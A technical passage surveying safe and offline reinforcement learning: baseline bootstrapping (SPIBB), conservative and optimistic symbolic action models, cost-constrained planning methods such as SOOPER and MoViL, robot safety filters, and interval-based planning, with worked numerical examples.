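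Planning directly on the counts beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced terrible policies, even with large datasets. The baseline rarely took some actions, so a few state-action pairs had only one or two records, and the planner favored pairs whose few records happened to be good. Deleting unseen actions would not have fixed this, because those pairs had records. The relaxed version of SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1 percent of runs. The original version did slightly worse, and could fall below the baseline with a low threshold and only ten recorded runs.

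Another method tested subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from each reward, where n is the number of records. It did very well on average with a penalty coefficient of 0.003. At 0.002 or below, it behaved like planning without a penalty. At 0.004 or above, the agent stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. Even at 0.003, the method had some very bad runs on small datasets.

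The benefit of copying depends on how good the baseline policy is. On random problems with 50 states and a poor baseline, SPIBB was too cautious with small datasets, and planning on the counts did better on average and in the worst runs. With a nearly optimal baseline, only the two SPIBB versions avoided serious losses in the worst runs.

A hard threshold treats an action with 19 records the same as one with none. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead limits how far the policy may move from the trusted one. In each state, the method multiplies the size of each action's change in probability by the uncertainty of its estimate, and the sum may not exceed a chosen budget. Suppose the uncertainty is 0.1 for "back" and 0.9 for "try", and the budget is 0.2. Moving probability p from "back" to "try" uses 0.1p + 0.9p = p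 of the budget, so the planner can raise "try" from 5 percent to at most 25 percent. The performance bound is looser than SPIBB's, but the method found better policies in tests.

### When nobody knows the baseline

Logs of human decisions often record what people did but not the probability of each choice. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates those probabilities from the same data. An action's estimated probability is the fraction of visits to the state in which it was taken. If the state was never visited, all actions get equal probability.

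Both rules set defaults. An untried action in a visited state gets probability 0, which has the same effect as deleting it. In a state with no data, SPIBB copies a policy that acts at random, even though the real operator might never act that way.

The estimate adds a term to the allowed loss:

(2R/(1 − γ)) × √((3KA + 4 ln(1/δ′))/(2M))

R is the largest absolute reward, M is the number of recorded runs, and δ′ controls the chance of a poor estimate. In the two-state problem, with δ′ = 0.05, the term is still 4.4 after 1,000 runs. Raising the threshold N cannot reduce it. If it could, someone could claim that an excellent policy had produced an empty dataset and receive a guarantee of matching that policy. The term depends on the number of runs rather than the number of steps because the steps within a run depend on each other.

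Simão and colleagues measured the practical loss on a simulated helicopter task with a final reward between −1 and 10, using 1,000 datasets of each size. The table shows average scores and, in brackets, the share of policies that beat the baseline's average. The copied baseline is a neural network trained to predict the recorded actions.

| Method | 3,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
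| True baseline, unchanged | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Copied baseline, unchanged | 1.47 (0.2%) | 1.88 (3.2%) |
| SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 (92.8%) | 3.34 (99.2%) |
| SPIBB, copied baseline | 2.29 (58.2%) | 2.97 (97.3%) |
| Soft version, true baseline | 2.99 (99.0%) | 3.54 (100%) |
| Soft version, copied baseline | 2.48 (76.0%) | 3.30 (99.6%) |
| Penalty based on counts | 0.37 (0.6%) | 3.16 (87.6%) |
| Q-learning network without safeguards | −0.77 (0.1%) | 0.25 (7.6%) |

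With 3,000 transitions, SPIBB lost nearly all of its average improvement when it did not know the baseline, but it still avoided the collapse of the last two methods. The states here are continuous, so the program counted nearby records as fractions of a record. On small random problems with a finite number of states, SPIBB did slightly better on average with an estimated baseline than with the true one. On small datasets, its worst results with the estimated baseline were close to that baseline's own worst results.

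### Sharing records between states

When there are many states, most pairs stay below the threshold, so SPIBB changes little of the trusted policy. Simão and Spaan's *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* (2019) uses problems in which a state is a list of features and each feature depends on only a few others. Ten yes/no features make 1,024 states. If the next value of each feature depends only on itself and one other, the model needs 40 probabilities per action instead of a separate distribution over next states for each of the 1,024 states. Their bound grows with the number of these probabilities, and the method needed up to about ten times fewer samples in tests. *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* (2019), by the same researchers, learns which features depend on each other when this isn't known in advance.

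Engelen and colleagues pool records from pairs that follow the same unknown probabilities. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. If ten such pairs have 20 records each, each counts as having 200. Pooling cut the data requirement by more than a factor of 100 in two of their five test problems. But a wrong estimate then affects all the pooled pairs, which made the worst runs worse. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced these losses in the problem where they tried it, and kept the saving in data.

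Like van Hulst and colleagues, they also delete any action whose best possible value is below what another action guarantees, which is a better reason for deletion than missing data. Their program computes these limits from the rewards and the possible next states, without using any probabilities. Deleting such actions reduced the data needed by up to a factor of 100 on two problems and had no effect on the other three. A more exact version ran for six hours and found no state-action pairs it could remove.

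Pooling is risky when the grouped states only look alike. Take the earlier group of x and y, and suppose "try" wrecks the machine in y, so the operator always tries in x and always turns back in y. With 100 records of each action and N = 20, "try" has enough data for SPIBB to trust its estimate, and SPIBB may choose it in both states. With N = 200, neither action has enough data, so SPIBB copies the operator's average behavior across the group and tries on half of its visits to y, where the operator never does. To copy the operator properly, the program has to look up the operator's choice in the original state, even if it plans with groups.

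Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) extend the approach to learned representations in *Deep SPI*. They study online learning, where the agent's current policy serves as the baseline for each update. They prove that keeping each new policy close enough to the current one ensures steady improvement, and they connect errors in the learned model to the quality of the state representation. On 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or beat strong existing methods, including the widely used PPO.

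### Symbolic models with learned preconditions

Symbolic planning offers a stronger guarantee for problems without randomness. A symbolic model describes a state as a list of facts, such as "truck at A" and "package at B". An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can work, and effects, the facts it changes. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that makes the goal true.

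Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, learn action models from logs of successful runs. For each action, the preconditions are all the facts that held every time the action was used, and the effects are all the facts it changed in at least one record.

Suppose the log contains one drive from A to B, made while the package was at B. The conservative model then requires "truck at A" and "package at B" for that drive. The second condition is unnecessary, so the planner misses valid plans that make the drive while the package is elsewhere. A second record of the same drive, with the package at C, removes that condition. If nobody picked up a package at C, that action is missing from the model, just as it would be under deletion.

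Every plan from this model works in reality. The learned preconditions include all the true ones, because the true ones held in every recorded success. The predicted next state is also right. If an action sets a fact that already held in every record, the log shows no change, but the model requires that fact beforehand, so it correctly predicts that the fact holds afterward.

The rule also works for the group of x and y if the state description includes the crack that distinguishes them. All 100 successes of "try" happened without a crack, so "no crack" becomes a precondition and the planner can't use "try" in y. If the description omits the crack, the planner can use "try" in both states. The guarantee assumes that the logs record every relevant fact and that actions have no random effects.

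The price is that the planner may find no plan. For new problems drawn from the same source as the logs, Stern and Juba prove that it fails with probability at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, if the number of recorded runs is at least

(2 ln d × A/ε) × (X + log₂(2A/δ))

A is the number of actions, X is the number of variables and d is the largest number of values a variable can take. The truck problem has three places, so A is 12 (six drives, three pickups and three deliveries), X is 2 and d is 4. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 3,600 runs are enough. That is a lot for such a small problem, but the number of runs grows only linearly with the number of variables.

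A model can fit the data without being safe. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) gives the example of a model with correct effects and no preconditions, which agrees with every successful run but permits actions that fail. Its method learns rules for types of objects, so data about one truck also applies to other trucks. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) extends safe learning to quantities such as fuel, though rounding errors can break the safety guarantee. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) covers actions whose effects depend on the situation.

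### Optimistic symbolic models

An optimistic learner permits an action unless the records rule it out, so its model allows every valid plan along with many that fail. Sreedharan and Katz (2023), in *Optimistic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Using Symbolic Model Estimates*, argue that optimism is better when the agent can undo its mistakes, for example by resetting a simulator. They accept that a conservative model is preferable when failures are serious or may leave the agent stuck. But with such a model, an agent that can safely experiment would miss solutions for no benefit.

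The agent's first model has no preconditions, and every action makes every fact true, so any single action appears to reach the goal. The agent executes several different plans and corrects the model after each result. Suppose it tries to drive the truck from A to B while the truck and the package are both at B, and the action fails. At least one fact that was false then must be a precondition. If the drive later succeeds with the truck at A and the package at B, "truck at A" is the only candidate left.

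Sreedharan and Katz prove that this process ends and finds a path to the goal if one exists, provided the planner always finds a plan when its model contains one. On 15 standard planning problems, the method solved seven within ten minutes, while Q-learning with random exploration solved four and R-MAX none. It solved all 15 when a human's hints about which actions work alike, such as picking up a red or a green block, let it share experience between those actions.

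*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) proposes that an agent keep both a conservative and an optimistic model. Any plan in the conservative model works, and if the optimistic model contains no plan, the problem has no solution. Otherwise, the data can't show whether the problem is solvable. With enough demonstrations, both models become the true one.

### What each guarantee is measured against

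Low default values, such as those behind HALT states, also keep a planner within the data, but their guarantees use a different standard.

| Method | What it guarantees | Standard of comparison | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low default value | a loss that shrinks with more data | best policy the data cover | the default is low enough |
| Deletion alone | every planned action has a record | none | every reachable group has a recorded action |
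| SPIBB | a loss of at most ζ, with high probability | baseline policy | the baseline is known and collected the data |
| Conservative symbolic model | every plan reaches its goal | the goal | full observation, no randomness |
| Optimistic symbolic model | a path to the goal, if one exists | the goal | mistakes can be undone |

None of the symbolic guarantees covers how efficient the plan is. A planner using a conservative model may find a 50-step plan when a five-step plan exists, because the log lacks an action that the shorter plan needs.

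The choice between a low default and copying matters most in rare situations that the operator handles well. Suppose an emergency occurred only three times in the log, and the operator pressed the stop button each time. If the threshold is 20, a planner with a low default gives every action in that state the same worst value. It can try to avoid the emergency, but once in one it has no basis for choosing the stop button, whereas SPIBB copies the operator and presses it.

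## Conservative defaults for safety costs

A low default reward keeps the planner away from unseen pairs, but using one means expressing a lost hour of production and an injured worker in the same units. Many methods therefore track harm as a separate safety cost with its own limit. The planner searches for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected total safety cost stays within the limit. Researchers call this problem a constrained Markov decision process.

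Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, explain that keeping safety costs separate from the reward stops an agent from earning a high reward through harmful behaviour. Subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward doesn't give the same protection, because a large enough reward outweighs any fixed penalty, even if the model predicted that reward by mistake. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, point out that no finite penalty can stop a badly calibrated model from ranking an unsafe action first.

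### Two defaults for every unseen pair

With a separate safety cost, an unseen pair needs one default for reward and another for cost. The cautious choice is a lower bound for reward and an upper bound for cost. If the safety cost is at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, the upper bound on discounted total cost is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Filling both tables with zeros can be cautious about reward but is optimistic about cost, because it treats every untried action as harmless.

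In the two-state problem, suppose the three known actions have no safety cost, "try" has a default safety cost of 10, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. From S, going to T and trying has a safety cost of 0.9 × 10 = 9. A policy that always does this exceeds the limit, so the planner can't use it.

A randomised policy can still take the action. If the planner chooses at random once, at the start, and goes to T to take "try" with probability p, the expected cost is 9p, so the limit allows any p up to 0.5/9, or 5.6 percent. Randomising increases the policy's value when the reward default for "try" is above 11.11, the same threshold as without a cost limit. With a reward default of 20, the randomised policy has a value of 0.944 × 10 + 0.056 × 18 = 10.44. With a reward default of 12, its value is only 10.04, but the planner still uses the whole cost allowance for that small gain.

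| Reward default | Cost default | Plan from S with a limit of 0.5 | Plan from S with a limit of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | stay | stay |
| 20 | 0 | go, then try | go, then try |
| 0 | 10 | stay | stay |
| 20 | 10 | go and try with probability 5.6%, otherwise stay | stay |

Setting the default cost to its maximum therefore does not rule out "try" unless the default reward is also low or the cost limit allows no risk.

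A penalty would make the choice here all-or-nothing. If the planner subtracts half the safety cost from the reward, it always stays in S when the reward default is 12 and always leaves when the default is 20.

### What a discounted limit lets through

Discounting also weakens the limit because later costs count for less. Suppose the policy chooses at random at every step in S, with a 0.58 percent chance of leaving to try. Its expected cost is still 0.5 and its expected reward is still 10.44, but it is now certain to try eventually, after about 171 steps in S on average. A plan without randomness can also meet the limit by staying in S for 28 steps before going and trying, which has an expected cost of 0.9²⁸ × 9 = 0.47. If an accident at step 30 is as bad as one at step 1, the limit should apply to the undiscounted cost over a fixed number of steps.

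Like a very low reward default, the upper bound can rule out known actions. In the earlier example, an action has a 1 percent chance per step of entering a group without data. A cost default of 10 for that group gives an expected cost of 0.83, which is over the limit even if the action itself is harmless. The planner can repeat the action only if the chance per step is below 0.58 percent. With finer groups, there may be no plan that meets the same limit with the same dataset.

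### A test before every action

Wendl and colleagues add to the cost a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty, instead of using the same upper bound everywhere. Their algorithm, SOOPER, learns online but starts with a policy prior, a cautious policy learned from old data or in a simulator.

1. Train several neural networks to predict the next state, and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.
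2. Add λ times this uncertainty to the safety cost of each pair. MOPO subtracts a similar penalty from the reward.
3. For each pair, estimate the expected total of these raised costs from taking the action and following the policy prior afterwards. Call this Q_c.
4. Before each action, add the discounted safety cost so far in the episode to γ^t × Q_c, where t is the number of steps already taken.
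5. If the sum is below the limit, take the action. Otherwise, let the policy prior choose.
6. After each episode, retrain the networks and improve the exploring policy.

In the two-state problem, suppose the policy prior stays in S and takes "back" in T, and Q_c for "try" is 10. "Go" passes the test because the policy prior would then return to S at no safety cost. In T, one step later, "try" adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 and fails, so the agent takes "back". Choosing at random doesn't get "try" past the test, because the test applies to the action itself. The agent can still get past it by waiting, since after 29 steps without safety cost, "try" adds only 0.9²⁹ × 10 = 0.47.

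Switching to the policy prior stays within the limit because each action that passes already has the policy prior's later costs included in its Q_c. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the limit in every episode of learning. They assume that

- the randomness in each step is Gaussian noise
- the dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly with the state and action, within known limits
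- the model's error margins contain the true dynamics
- the policy prior stays within the limit under every model that the initial knowledge allows.

The proof also requires a large λ. The formula for λ multiplies four factors: the largest cost per step, γ/(1 − γ), one plus the square root of the number of state variables, and the width of the error margin divided by the standard deviation of the noise. It also includes a technical constant, assumed in this example to be at most 1. With a maximum cost of 1, γ = 0.9, four state variables, a margin width of 2 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, λ is 9 × 3 × 20 = 540. An uncertainty of 0.001 at the first step then adds 0.54 to the cost, which is enough on its own to fail the test.

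For reward, SOOPER does the opposite, adding a bonus for uncertainty. An unfamiliar pair therefore looks both rewarding and dangerous, like "try" in the last row of the table above. The exploring policy trains in simulation, where a run ends at any pair that fails the test and gives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the policy prior would earn from there. Apart from the bonus, proposing "try" in T earns 9, the same as "back", so the exploring policy does better by looking for actions that pass. Data from those actions can reduce the uncertainty about similar actions that fail, which may then pass later. In a table with a separate row for each pair, data from other rows would not reduce the uncertainty about "try", so it would stay blocked until discounting allowed it to pass.

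Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the dynamics differed from those the policy prior had trained on. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning on all five, and no other method that did so got clearly more reward. In a robot navigation task, they trained the policy prior offline on 2 million recorded transitions, using MOPO with a cost limit. SOOPER improved on this policy and again stayed within the limit. They also used SOOPER to train a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, SOOPER ended with about twice the policy prior's reward while its average cost stayed within the limit.

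These results are averages, over 128 runs at a time in most of the simulations, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit. The experiments also reset the system after each episode, which isn't possible if one bad trial wrecks the machine. Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets to future work.

### Certifying actions from a fixed dataset

An offline planner can't reduce its uncertainty by testing safer actions first. In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) use the dataset to learn which states still allow the planner to continue safely. They set the limit on expected cost to zero, so a risky action remains unacceptable even if the planner takes it only some of the time or delays it.

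MoViL finds the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can avoid violations forever. It first removes the states that are themselves violations. Each later round removes any state with no action that is certain to lead to a remaining state. If a car is moving so fast that it will hit a wall in three steps whatever it does, its state remains after two of these rounds and is removed in the third.

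With a fixed dataset, only recorded actions can keep a state in the set. This amounts to a pessimistic default, because unrecorded escape routes don't count. A network estimates how often the recorded actions in a state cause no violation and lead to a state still in the set. The state stays if this share is at least 10 percent, or if a recorded run continued safely from it for as many steps as the round requires.

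Two more networks then estimate the probability that an action causes no violation and leads to a remaining state. The system certifies the action if the lower estimate is at least 0.99. For an unseen pair, the default is again whatever the networks output, and both estimates may be too high.

At run time, a policy trained to copy the best low-cost runs proposes an action. If the action fails certification, the system generates nine variations and takes whichever of the ten actions has the lowest predicted cost. None of the ten has to pass certification, so the system may still take the original action. Choosing the lowest estimate also allows model exploitation, because it favours actions whose cost the network underestimates.

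Wang and Zhang prove that the elimination recovers a safe set of states if transitions are deterministic and the network's errors are small enough. The theorem doesn't cover the choice among ten candidates or the networks that certify actions.

The method was first tested on a simulated car steering around a round obstacle, where it is possible to compute which states are safe. It classified 0.42 percent of the unsafe states as safe and 0.62 percent of the safe states as unsafe. FISOR, an earlier offline method, classified no unsafe states as safe, but it classified 5.52 percent of the safe states as unsafe.

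Wang and Zhang then tested MoViL on 17 robot and driving tasks, with 60 episodes on each. The benchmark allowed a safety cost of up to 10 per episode. MoViL stayed within this limit on every task, averaging about 0.4 on the robot tasks and 0.3 on the driving tasks. These were the lowest averages among the seven methods compared, but still above the researchers' goal of zero. MoViL's caution reduced its reward somewhat. On the driving tasks, it averaged 0.58 on the benchmark's reward scale, while the best-scoring method averaged 0.71 but slightly exceeded the cost limit on average.

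Wang and Zhang also tested the parts of their method separately on the eight robot tasks. The copying policy alone earned the most reward but came close to the cost limit. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted cost earned much less reward than the full method and had a higher cost. The cost predictions were therefore the weaker safeguard, although the system relies on them whenever certification fails.

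### What caution costs

If several networks estimate the safety cost, the cautious choice is the highest estimate, just as RAVL takes the lowest Q-value for reward. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) reports that training an online learner on the lowest estimate led to dangerous violations, while training on the highest led to worse solutions. Its method uses the average, which isn't a cautious default for an unseen pair, but an online learner can correct the value.

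They also found that a fixed limit on predicted cost can stop learning. Early estimates were high because the agent was still unsafe, so a low limit ruled out nearly every plan. Their method instead accepts plans that do at least as well as its learned safe policy on both predicted reward and predicted cost. On seven tasks, its cost per episode ranged from 0.3 to 5.4, compared with 34 to 179 for a similar planner that ignored safety. The loss of reward ranged from 2 percent in a simple navigation task to 70 percent in a button-pressing task.

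*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measured how often safety filters reject harmless actions. The filters checked each action a planner proposed and braked if they rejected it. The task was to push a ball through a U-shaped maze containing one randomly placed block. The filters took as input a neural network's encoding of camera images of the maze. This encoding can map a safe state and an unsafe one to nearly the same numbers.

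Mootz and colleagues sorted recorded transitions into groups with similar encodings and actions. If a filter gives one answer per group, it can't refuse a harmful transition without also refusing every safe one in the same group. They define the overlap as the share of all safe transitions that fall in groups containing a harmful one, and prove that a filter that accepts no recorded harm must refuse at least this share. The overlap was 96 to 97 percent for the planner's own encoding, but 44 to 46 percent for a separate encoding trained only to predict safety. With twice as many groups of encodings, the figures fell to 84 to 86 percent and 37 percent.

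The filters in the driving test of the ball used trained classifiers, which can distinguish actions within a group. Mootz and colleagues set each filter to accept about 2 percent of harmful actions. They ran 150 episodes with each filter, and the goal was reachable in 109 of them.

| What the filter uses | Safe recorded actions refused | Reachable goals reached | Stopped before a reachable goal | All episodes ending in a contact |
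|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 72% | 0% | 48% |
| True positions and speeds | 26% | 74% | 22% | 3% |
| Planner's encoding | 30% | 39% | 61% | 4% |
| Planner's encoding, also trained on safety labels | 32% | 32% | 68% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoding | 19% | 72% | 22% | 7% |

With the planner's encoding, the filter reduced the number of episodes with contact from about 72 to 6, but the planner reached about 36 fewer goals. Adding safety labels to the encoding's training left only one or two contacts, with a loss of about 44 goals. With the separate encoding, 10 or 11 contacts remained and there was no net loss of goals.

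The planner's encoding did badly because it left out the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was harmful in one and safe in the other. With the planner's encoding, the filter refused the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted it in both in the other 116. It met the 2 percent target for harmful actions overall, but accepted 15 percent of those that were harmful because of the block, compared with 3 percent with the separate encoding.

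A stricter target makes the filter refuse more safe actions. When Mootz and colleagues lowered the accepted share of harmful actions to 0.2 percent, the filter with the planner's encoding refused 67 percent of the safe ones. At 20 percent, it refused 4 percent. Setting the threshold also requires recorded examples of harmful actions, at least 49 for a target of 2 percent and 999 for 0.1 percent. The guarantee assumes that new harmful actions resemble these examples, but the examples came from random actions, while a planner chooses actions deliberately. The study covers only one maze and one learned model, so the refusal rates may be quite different elsewhere.

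### When no action passes

A planner also needs a rule for when every action fails the test. This can happen because no safe action exists, the cost estimates are too high, or the search missed the safe actions. If 16 candidates are generated randomly and each has a 10 percent chance of passing, all 16 fail 18.5 percent of the time.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) describes a planner that improves one plan step by step under a safety constraint. At each decision, it reports either that the plan satisfies the constraint in the model or that it found no such plan nearby. A safe plan may still exist further away. Searching harder might find it, but would also increase the risk of model exploitation.

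Zhong and colleagues specify four responses, in this order:

1. **Stop.** Use a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for every state in the robot's operating range.
2. **Recover.** Reverse the latest movements to return to the last state where some action passed.
3. **Replan.** Generate more candidates, with more variety and a shorter horizon.
4. **Call a human.** Ask a person to take control, and save the observations for later analysis.

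The robot is supposed to try the listed responses in order until one succeeds. If it followed this rule literally, it would never get past the first response, the verified stop, because that is always available. Presumably the robot stops and then tries the other responses from a standstill.

Stopping can itself cause harm. A robot moving at 2 metres per second and slowing by 2 metres per second every second needs 1 metre to stop. If a wall is 0.8 metres away, the robot hits it at about 0.9 metres per second. The robot therefore has to make sure it can stop safely before it needs to. Zhong and colleagues reject any action that would leave too little room to brake, even if the action itself causes no collision. A heavier load can lengthen the stopping distance and invalidate the earlier check.

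Zhong and colleagues, who work for a control-technology company, tested the approach in simulation, with 600 episodes of household-style robot tasks for each version. They have not tried it on a real robot. Without checks, 18 percent of episodes had a collision. Checking only the next step for collisions reduced this to 11 percent, and the full set of checks, including stopping distance, reduced it to 4 percent. With the full checks, the robot got stuck in 17 percent of episodes instead of 12. Adding a learned ranking of the permitted actions reduced collisions to 3 percent and raised task success from 55 to 62 percent, with 8 percent fallback use. The checks can exclude only hazards included in their model of the robot and its surroundings, which may explain the remaining collisions.

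A learned model may have no data on stopping in the states where stopping matters most. If the log contains no emergency stop at high speed, stopping at high speed is an unseen state-action pair. An upper-bound default gives it the same cost as every other untried action, and copying the operator, as SPIBB does, doesn't help if the operator never faced that situation. Evidence about stopping then has to come from physics or separate tests. Mootz and colleagues, for example, tested their braking rule in 2,500 simulated runs, and the ball came to rest without a later contact in all of them.

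## Planning with a range or a probability distribution instead of one default

A planner can give an unseen pair a lowest and a highest possible value, which represents uncertainty that a single default leaves out. It then solves the model once with each value. In the two-state problem, the range for "try" is 0 to 20. At 0 the planner stays in S, and at 20 it goes to T and tries, so the plan depends on the default.

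If an engineer can rule out any value above 11, going to T to try the unseen action is worth at most 9.9. The planner in S therefore stays whichever end of the range it uses, and the exact default no longer matters there. The upper limit would have to be 9 or less to settle the choice in T as well.

### Ranges for rewards and probabilities

*Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 2013; the paper dates from 1997) uses a bounded-parameter MDP, in which each reward and each transition probability is a range. The model represents every ordinary MDP that fits within those ranges. Dean, Givan and Leach designed it for grouped states. If an action leads to group B with probability 0.3 from one state in a group and 0.5 from another, the range is 0.3 to 0.5.

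To solve such a model, they use interval value iteration. The pessimistic version works as follows.

1. Rank the next states by their current estimated values.
2. Give each next state its minimum probability.
3. Hand out the remaining probability from the lowest-valued state upwards, without exceeding any state's maximum.
4. Make a Bellman backup with these probabilities, and repeat from step 1 until the values settle.

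The optimistic version starts from the highest-valued state in step 3. Suppose "try" earns 1 and leads to S with probability 0.2 to 0.6, to T with probability 0.1 to 0.5, and to a wreck worth 0 with probability 0.1 to 0.4. The minimum probabilities add up to 0.4, which leaves 0.6 to assign. The pessimistic version adds 0.3 to the wreck and 0.3 to T, so the next state is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 5.6 on average. The optimistic version adds 0.4 to S and 0.2 to T, for an average of 8.7. "Try" is then worth between 6.04 and 8.83, so "back", worth 9, is better even in the optimistic version.

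Dean and colleagues prove that the pessimistic plan earns at least its computed value in every MDP within the ranges and in the original problem before grouping. No policy can earn more than the optimistic values, so the pessimistic plan falls short of the best policy by at most the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic values. With "try" between 0 and 20, the loss from S is at most 18 − 10 = 8. If the upper limit for "try" is 11, the loss is zero.

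If S and T are the only states in the model, the engineer has to add an absorbing state with zero reward to let the value of a fully unknown pair fall to 0. Suppose the reward for "try" can range from 0 to 2, and the probability of each next state from 0 to 1. Without that absorbing state, the worst outcome is a reward of 0 and a return to T, which is worth 8.1.

Robust planning means planning for the worst model in a set, and some familiar defaults are special cases of it. Ni and colleagues prove that using only recorded actions in backups is equivalent to robust planning in which each unseen pair leads to an absorbing state and may have any reward within the allowed limits. In the worst case, the reward is the lowest allowed at every step, so ignoring an unseen action amounts to giving it the lowest possible value, provided the state has at least one recorded action to use instead.

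"Lower" and "upper" can both refer to the worst case, rather than to a bad and a good model. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), which presents a software package for these problems, describes an adversary that picks probabilities within the ranges to either minimise or maximise the result. In the algorithm of *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the adversary minimises in both calculations, so the two numbers converge on one worst-case probability of success from below and above. The gap between them shows how precise the calculation is so far, not how likely success would be in a better model.

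### A test for which missing pairs matter

With one unseen pair, solving the model at the lowest and highest defaults in the range is enough to test whether the default matters. Each policy's value changes linearly with the default, so a policy that is best at both ends of the range is also best in between.

Solving the model twice, once with every unseen pair at its lowest value and once with every unseen pair at its highest, can fail when there are several such pairs. Suppose "left" earns 1 and leads to one untested action, "right" earns 0 and leads to another, and each untested action is worth between 0 and 20. If both are worth 0, "left" is better by 1 to 0. If both are worth 20, "left" is better by 19 to 18. But if the action after "left" is worth 0 and the one after "right" is worth 20, "right" is better by 18 to 1. Both solutions choose "left", so they miss this case.

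Van Hulst and colleagues give a stricter condition, which they use to guide exploration. An action is certainly best if its lowest possible Q-value is at least as high as the highest possible Q-value of every other action in that state. "Left" fails this test because its lowest value is 1 and the highest value of "right" is 18. In the two-state problem with an upper limit of 11, "stay" passes because its lowest value is 10 and the highest value of any other action is 9.9.

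The same calculation can tell an engineer where to spend effort:

- If one action in a state passes the test, no further data can change the choice there.
- If none passes, but the system can't reach the state under any plan still in contention, the choice can wait.
- Otherwise, find the unseen pairs that keep the ranges overlapping, and narrow those first.

Asking an expert often takes less effort than running a trial, but it helps only if the answer moves a limit past a threshold. An expert who lowers the limit for "try" from 20 to 15 adds information but doesn't change the plan, because 15 is still above 11.11.

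Planning with ranges takes a little over twice the usual computation, because the planner solves the model twice and each sweep needs one extra sort of the states. Testing every unseen pair separately takes more computation. In the earlier example with 1,000 groups and about 4,100 unseen pairs, raising the pairs one at a time requires solving the model about 4,100 more times. Van Hulst and colleagues call the optimisation intractable for sets of models with no convenient structure, so their practical version uses ranges.

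The test is unreliable if the ranges are wrong. If the true value of "try" is 14 and the engineer wrote 11, the engineer will wrongly conclude from the test that the matter is settled. Ranges can also be too cautious in combination. Interval models let the adversary choose separately for each pair, so the pessimistic solution assumes that all the untested actions are bad at once, which may be far less likely than any one of them being bad.

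### Separating grouping from chance

A wide range can come from missing data or from grouping unlike states, and the two need different remedies. *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, treats the grouped model as a two-player game. In each group, the first player picks an original state, the second picks an action available in that state, and chance then decides the next group. The first player represents the uncertainty that grouping adds. Solving the game once with the first player opposing the second, and once with the first player helping, gives a lower and an upper limit on the best result a planner could achieve. A similar pair of solutions gives limits on the worst result.

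The earlier one-step problem shows why the separation helps. "Left" earns 1 in x and 0 in y, and "right" does the opposite. In the game, the planner sees which state the first player picked and can always earn 1, so the lower and upper limits on the best result are both 1. The limits on the worst result are both 0. If one player made both choices, the analysis could show only that results lie between 0 and 1. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes the limits from such merged models as very loose.

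The game's solution applies to a planner that can tell x from y when it acts. Dean's pessimistic plan uses one action per group, so its guarantee also holds for an agent that sees only the group.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues start from a complete description of the original problem, so their method doesn't fill in missing data. Combining it with a range for an unseen pair can still show which remedy is needed. In the version of T that consists of x and y, "try" is worth 15 in x and has no data in y. If its default in y is fixed at 0, the first player can make T worth 9 by picking y or 15 by picking x, so the planner in S stays in one solution and leaves in the other. The solutions disagree even with the default fixed, so the disagreement comes from grouping x and y together.

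If T is split into x and y, "go" leads to each with equal probability. Leaving S is then worth 11.34 if the default in y is 0 and 15.75 if it is 20, and both are better than staying. The planner can therefore leave S without knowing anything about "try" in y. The missing data affect only what it should do if it reaches y.

*A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) automates this kind of splitting. The program uses the gap between the two limits to measure how good the grouping is and to decide where to refine it, then solves the game again. Storm, a program for checking probabilistic models, runs a similar loop and returns the limits once they are precise enough. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds action labels to the same kind of game so that the solution can serve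 as a policy.

### Averaging over possible models

A range doesn't show whether one end is far more plausible than the other. A Bayesian planner assigns a probability to each model that fits the data and chooses the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over those models.

Suppose "try" earns 2 per step forever with probability q and 0 forever otherwise. If the agent can never leave once it has tried, leaving S is better when q exceeds 0.56, as calculated earlier, and planning with the distribution leads to the same decision as planning with a single default of 20q.

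The answer changes if one trial reveals the reward and the agent can still take "back". The agent can then go to T, try once, and continue only if the reward is 2. After a reward of 0 it is in T with 9 still to come, or 8.1 counted from the moment of the trial. The whole plan is worth

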